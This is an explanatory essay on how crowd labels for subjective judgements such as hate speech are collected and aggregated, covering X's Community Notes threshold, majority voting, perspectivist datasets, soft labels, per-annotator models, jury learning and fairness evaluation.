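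A note's quality term can fall when another person on the note's own side rates it helpful, because the model may treat the rating as further evidence that the note appeals to one side. Supporters therefore can't be sure of getting a note published by recruiting like-minded friends, which makes the system harder to manipulate.

*Needs More Ratings* counts 529,847 notes that passed every test in X's main model except the 0.40 threshold. They make up more than one in six of the roughly three million notes in the system, so the total share that X withholds must be at least that high. These figures don't show how many of the withheld notes were correct.

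### True notes that divide people

The quality term measures agreement between camps, and the program does not check facts. Suppose the first note correctly says that a politician supported by the smaller camp misquoted a crime figure. If the politician's supporters reject the note, it gets a large viewpoint term and a small quality term, as divisive notes generally do (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). A false attack on the same politician could receive the same ratings, and lowering the threshold to 0.30 would then publish both.

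The rule can also pass a false note if both camps make the same mistake. Measuring the accuracy of the published and hidden notes requires checking their claims against independent evidence.

The rule is also weaker at protecting minorities that don't line up with the main division. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's program places viewpoints on a single line "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns for real ones), and X expects to add more dimensions as its data grows. Suppose members of a small religious group make up 5% of each camp, and 90% of other raters find a note about their religion helpful, but only 10% of the group do. The average rating is 0.86 in both camps, so the note's viewpoint term is zero and its quality term is 0.66. X would show the note despite objections from nearly all of the group.

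## Whose judgement should a label record, and how can it be kept?

Someone has to decide what a set of crowd labels is for before anyone can repair it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two options. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with text.) Prescriptive labels apply one written rule, and annotators are supposed to set their own opinions aside. A company needs these if it wants software to enforce its content policy. Descriptive labels record each annotator's opinion, as a survey does, which is what a researcher needs to learn how people differ over hate speech.

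Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between recording annotators' own opinions and having annotators apply a single standard. The instructions are loose enough for annotators to rely on their own opinions, but the datasets' makers then merge the answers and lose those opinions.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets from the collection by Davidson and colleagues. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

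| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but the short definition made no visible difference, which suggests that annotators who got it still followed their own views. A dataset maker who supplies only a paragraph of definition may therefore think she has prescriptive labels when she mostly has the annotators' opinions.

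### The case for a written rule

If a site with a written rule removes the comment "People like you are why this town is finished", the commenter can ask which clause it broke. A majority vote records no reason for the label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority voting can also produce contradictory labels. Two posts may contain the same phrase and get opposite labels because different annotators happened to judge them.

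When annotators follow a rule, their disagreements are also useful to the dataset's makers. A disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the makers can fix either problem.

These advantages depend on people being able to see the rule and how annotators used it. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021. Even when a dataset's guidelines are public, annotators usually don't record which guideline they used for each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they do. A reviewer could then find every post labelled under one guideline and relabel those posts if the guideline changed.

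The people who write a rule may also leave out those it affects most. Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators even when everyone is supposed to apply the same rule, because annotators still use their own judgement where a rule is unclear.

### The claims of the majority and the target group

The democratic argument for majority rule is that when everyone has to live with one decision, and nobody has a better claim to be right, following the majority disappoints the fewest people. This supports a vote among the people the decision affects much more than it supports letting two out of three crowd workers choose a label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) add in *Jury Learning* that democracies usually restrain their majorities, for example with a second chamber of parliament.

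Members of the target group can claim to have more at stake, since they suffer the harm if abuse stays up. They can also claim to know more, since they may recognise a coded insult that outsiders read as harmless. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities under discussion labelled differently from graduate students because they drew on their own experience.

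The argument for deferring to members of the target group because they know more is strongest when a member can explain what outsiders missed. The argument for deferring to them because the posts harm them holds even if they aren't better judges, but it also applies to other people, since an author whose post is removed has something at stake. Deferring to the target group can mean removing fewer posts. In the ratings that Suvarna and colleagues collected, members called posts toxic less often than outsiders did.

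### Perspectivism

Perspectivists hold that some judgements have no single right answer, so a dataset should keep the different answers. *The Consensus Trap* takes this view and describes a shift towards "pluralistic aggregation", which treats disagreement as information.

A more modest argument also supports keeping annotators' individual answers. Even if a right answer exists, nobody may know yet which annotators found it, and a dataset maker who discards the losing votes can't check later. This argument holds even if most dissenters are wrong.

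Mistakes are harder to find under the perspectivist position. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that when every opinion is welcome, a dataset maker can't easily tell a sincere difference of belief from a careless click. Low agreement is then no longer evidence of poor work.

### Prejudiced annotators

Suppose ten annotators judge a post claiming that one race is less intelligent than others, and three call it harmless because they believe the claim. Those three are wrong under a written rule against such claims. A majority vote also overrules them, but it would label the post harmless if seven of the ten had called it that.

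This case is hardest for perspectivists, who seem committed to preserving a racist judgement as one more valid view. Their best reply is that recording an opinion doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A researcher can use the three labels to measure how common the prejudice is, and a developer can leave them out when training a moderation system.

The developer needs a moral standard to justify excluding prejudiced annotators, and the votes don't provide one. A member of group T who keeps spotting coded insults and a racist who keeps denying open ones both consistently disagree with the majority. The developer can tell them apart only by the content of their judgements or by other evidence about the annotators.

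### Divided target groups

If members of a target group disagree, a developer can't simply defer to "the community". Chance and colleagues found that their annotators agreed about slurs aimed at their own groups only slightly more than random labelling would produce, and concluded that membership alone doesn't make a label reliable. A majority vote among members overrules a minority inside the group.

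A site can at least settle such cases openly with a written rule. It might allow a reclaimed slur unless the writer aims it at a particular person. Some members will dislike that rule, but they can see it and object to it. Members can also explain before any vote which uses are friendly, which are hostile and which they disagree about.

### When a platform has to decide

A platform can store every opinion about a post, but it still has to leave the post up or take it down. Suppose 34% of annotators call a post abusive, as with the earlier post about group T. If the platform thinks exposing one person to abuse is as bad as taking an acceptable post away from one person, it should leave the post up. If it thinks exposure is twice as bad, then for every 100 readers, the harm is 68 (34 × 2) if the post stays up and 66 if it is removed, so the platform should remove it.

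With those weights, the cut-off is one third instead of one half. If the platform keeps the spread of answers, it can choose that cut-off deliberately and change it without collecting new labels. X's Community Notes instead requires support from opposing camps.

The platform can also put a warning over a divisive post or let users choose what to hide, which avoids some all-or-nothing decisions. This works for insults, which some readers tolerate and others don't. It is less suited to threats, because the target may be in danger whatever other readers choose to see.

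### Publishing every annotator's answer

The cheapest repair is to stop throwing information away, since dataset makers already have the individual answers before they merge them. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four amounts of information that a dataset can include:

| What the dataset includes | What its users can find out |
|---|---|
| One gold label per item | Which answer won |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | How divided the annotators were |
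| Each annotator's labels, under an anonymous number | Whether the same people kept dissenting |
| Each annotator's labels and background | Whether the dissenters had a background in common |

They urge dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels and, where they can do so responsibly, background information, along with a record of how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them. Later users can then choose their own aggregation rule and test whether the choice matters, though publishing the labels doesn't by itself make any model fairer.

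### Training on the spread of answers

A developer can also train a model on the proportions, known as soft labels. The soft label for the post about group T is 0.34, the share of annotators who called it abusive. Training on the majority label, 0, would instead push the model towards certainty that the post is fine.

*Can we get smarter than majority vote?* compared several ways of using individual answers to train a classifier for "marginally abusive" tweets. Majority vote was hard to beat. Models that predicted each annotator's answers also performed well, but were more prone to learning chance patterns in the training data. The paper recommends soft labels over single answers, and a minimum number of labels per annotator.

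With three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but a model can learn finer proportions from many similar posts.

### One output per annotator

Davani and colleagues went further and predicted each annotator's answers separately, using the hate speech dataset with 18 annotators that Prabhakaran and colleagues had examined. Their model, much like the one Orlikowski and colleagues later tested, combined a shared language model trained on everyone's labels with a small output for each annotator trained only on that person's labels. To produce a single label, they took a majority vote among the 18 predictions.

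This shared model scored 59.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much hate speech a model finds with how often its flags are right. An ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Eighteen separate models scored lower, at 53.5, because each was trained on only one person's labels. The shared model took 22 minutes to train, compared with 21 for the ordinary model and 158 for the separate models.

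These scores still measure agreement with the majority's answer, so they show that delaying the vote can help a model predict the majority, but not that it serves a minority better.

The predictions were also useful for finding posts likely to divide people. Davani and colleagues calculated

uncertainty = "hateful" predictions × "not hateful" predictions ÷ (all predictions)²

The uncertainty is 0 if all 18 predictions match and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if they split nine to nine. This measure tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual estimates of a model's confidence. It averaged 0.049 when the final label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a site could send the most divided predictions to a human moderator. A few errors had almost no uncertainty, so the moderator would not see them.

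The method beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions, or on four when the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, and most of the differences were small. Training a separate output for each annotator takes many labels from that person. The 18 hate speech annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each, far more than most crowd workers do.

Newer models therefore often represent each annotator as a short list of learned numbers, as Xu and Jurgens explain in their survey. Annotators with similar habits get similar numbers, so the model can use what it learned from one to predict another's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) similarly sorts annotators into clusters by how often they agree.

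### Competitions and tests since 2025

Since 2021, researchers have run Learning With Disagreements, a competition in which teams train on the same data and predict hidden answers. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which covered only subjective tasks, such as detecting offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, in which fifteen teams submitted predictions for irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another.

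One part of the competition was to predict how each annotator would label each item. The baseline in the table always predicts the most common label. For irony and inference, the error is essentially the share of wrong predictions. For the other two, it is the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's rating, as a share of the whole scale.

| Task | Annotators in the dataset | Best error | Baseline error |
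|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Same meaning | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Predictions were much better when the same four people had labelled everything. Those four had also explained their answers in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations, which ordinary crowd datasets rarely contain. On the irony data, which had hundreds of annotators, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline.

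The competition's overall winner gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible, along with the new text. These examples produced large gains, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. No team had to predict the answers of annotators missing from the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these systems handle new people.

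In the other part, systems had to predict the spread of answers. For irony, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. A site that used such predictions to tell whether 34% or 50% of readers objected would often be wrong.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets to find out which annotators' ratings these methods predict least accurately. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people had given the same text a different rating. Although the methods are intended to preserve unusual opinions, the more an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that person's ratings.

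Some of those people may have been careless, and nobody can predict random clicks well. The algorithms also included simple averages, which are bound to fit outliers badly. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model with an output for every annotator represents dissenters accurately.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that the algorithms did worse on annotators who supplied fewer labels. This seems to conflict with Davani and colleagues' trouble with annotators who gave few labels. But the newer analysis compared annotators within the same dataset, so it doesn't show that a dataset in which everybody labels only 20 items is large enough.

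### Choosing a jury

All of these methods still need a way to choose a final answer. In jury learning, the developer chooses which kinds of people should decide, and in what proportion. Gordon and colleagues built such a system from the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. Like a film recommendation service, it uses each annotator's past ratings and background, along with the text of a new comment, to predict how that person would rate it.

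Suppose a developer sets up a jury of twelve to judge the post about group T. Ratings run from 0 to 4, and an average of at least 1 counts as toxic. If the system predicts average ratings of 2.4 for T members and 0.6 for M members, the verdict depends on the seats:

| T members | M members | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | Not toxic |
| 3 | 9 | 1.05 | Toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.50 | Toxic |

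T makes up 20% of the pool, so a jury with the same proportions would have two T members and would pass the post. Giving T a third seat would make the jury reject it. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision and show it to the developer.

T members would give different ratings, so the result also depends on which of them are on the jury. The system therefore draws 100 juries with the same make-up and uses the median result. It can also report how many juries reached each verdict. A developer can vary the make-up by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women.

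In tests on new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Predictions improved most for Black annotators, with the average error falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

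Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The proportion of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments the annotators also disagreed about.

Some of that 13.6% may have come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. The jury system predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard classifier even when the mix of annotators stayed the same. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original pool, using the jury system for both, would isolate the effect of the choice of jurors.

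The system also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a bad jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a company might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend that companies publish the jury's make-up so that people can challenge it. The "jurors" are predictions of how people would label an example, so no one examines the example or discusses it with others. Members of the groups on the jury would need to check whether the system represents them fairly.

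### Training on the target group's labels

Suvarna and colleagues trained copies of the language model Llama 3.1 on different labels for the same posts. They then tested each copy on 669 new posts, treating labels from members of the target group as the correct answers.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Members' and outsiders' labels combined | 74.9% |
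| Members' labels | 75.2% |

They conclude that members' labels are a better guide. But the advantage is only 0.3 percentage points over the combined labels, or about two posts out of 669, and about 19 posts over outsiders' labels. Most of the improvement on the original model came from training on human labels of any kind for posts like these.

The test also favours the model trained on members' labels, because members supplied the answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to match their views, but the test can't show that their views are the ones to match.

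The finished model beat existing systems overall. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7%, and Perspective scored 58.6%. But o4-mini was more accurate than the finished model on posts about Black people (74.6% against 71.8%), and the two tied at 67.9% on posts about Jewish people. The existing systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

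Combining labels from members and outsiders may be a sensible compromise where members are hard to recruit. It came within two posts of the best result, with half of its labels from outsiders. But it still requires enough members, which most crowd datasets don't ensure.

### More annotators

Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes "dozens, if not hundreds" of annotators. Labelling 10,000 comments three times each takes 30,000 judgements. In a study by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, estimates of polarisation settled at roughly 20 annotators per comment, which would take 200,000 judgements for the same 10,000 comments.

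A developer could save money by starting with three annotators and adding more only if they disagree. But all three would agree on about a third of posts like the one about group T, so those posts would not get more annotators. Collecting many judgements for the test set and fewer for the training set is safer, because the developer could at least measure what the model gets wrong.

Written rules cost money too, because annotators need training and enough time to consult them, and somebody has to revise them when they prove unclear.

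### Privacy and stereotyping

Information about annotators' backgrounds helps researchers check whose judgement a label reflects, but it can also identify the annotators. The form that the moderators used to design juries had four options for gender, seven for race and four for politics, which makes 112 combinations, or 560 with five age bands added. A dataset with 1,000 annotators would average fewer than two people per combination, so somebody who knew an annotator might be able to pick out their answers. Gordon and colleagues warn that this could expose private facts such as sexual orientation, and suggest telling annotators about the risk before they start.

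Dataset makers can reduce the risk by publishing broader demographic categories or leaving demographics out. Models that learn only from people's past labels don't need this information, but without it nobody can check whether a model works worse for one group.

Small groups also invite stereotyping. If a dataset contains only two people with a certain combination of traits, a model may treat their opinions as typical of everyone like them. Xu and Jurgens warn that a model meant to amplify a minority's views can end up misrepresenting them. The jury system does not fill a seat when the dataset has too few people with the requested traits. It also shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group, so that developers can see disagreement within the group. Group-aware reward models for chatbots also risk stereotyping.

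### Evaluation without a single right answer

If several answers are acceptable, accuracy against a single gold label no longer measures success. Researchers can compare the predicted and actual proportions of annotators who chose each answer, or test how well a model predicts each annotator's answers, but they still have to decide whose answers are most important to predict correctly.

Suppose one model gets 10% of M members' answers wrong and 40% of T members' answers wrong, while another gets 20% wrong for both. If T members supplied a fifth of the labels, the first model has an average error of 16% and the second 20%. A developer who looks only at the average will choose the first model, even though it gets twice as many of T members' answers wrong.

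Reporting each group's error separately shows the gap between groups but doesn't determine which model is fairer. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report such gaps without a standard for how large a gap is acceptable. Developers could set that limit before testing and publish it with the results.
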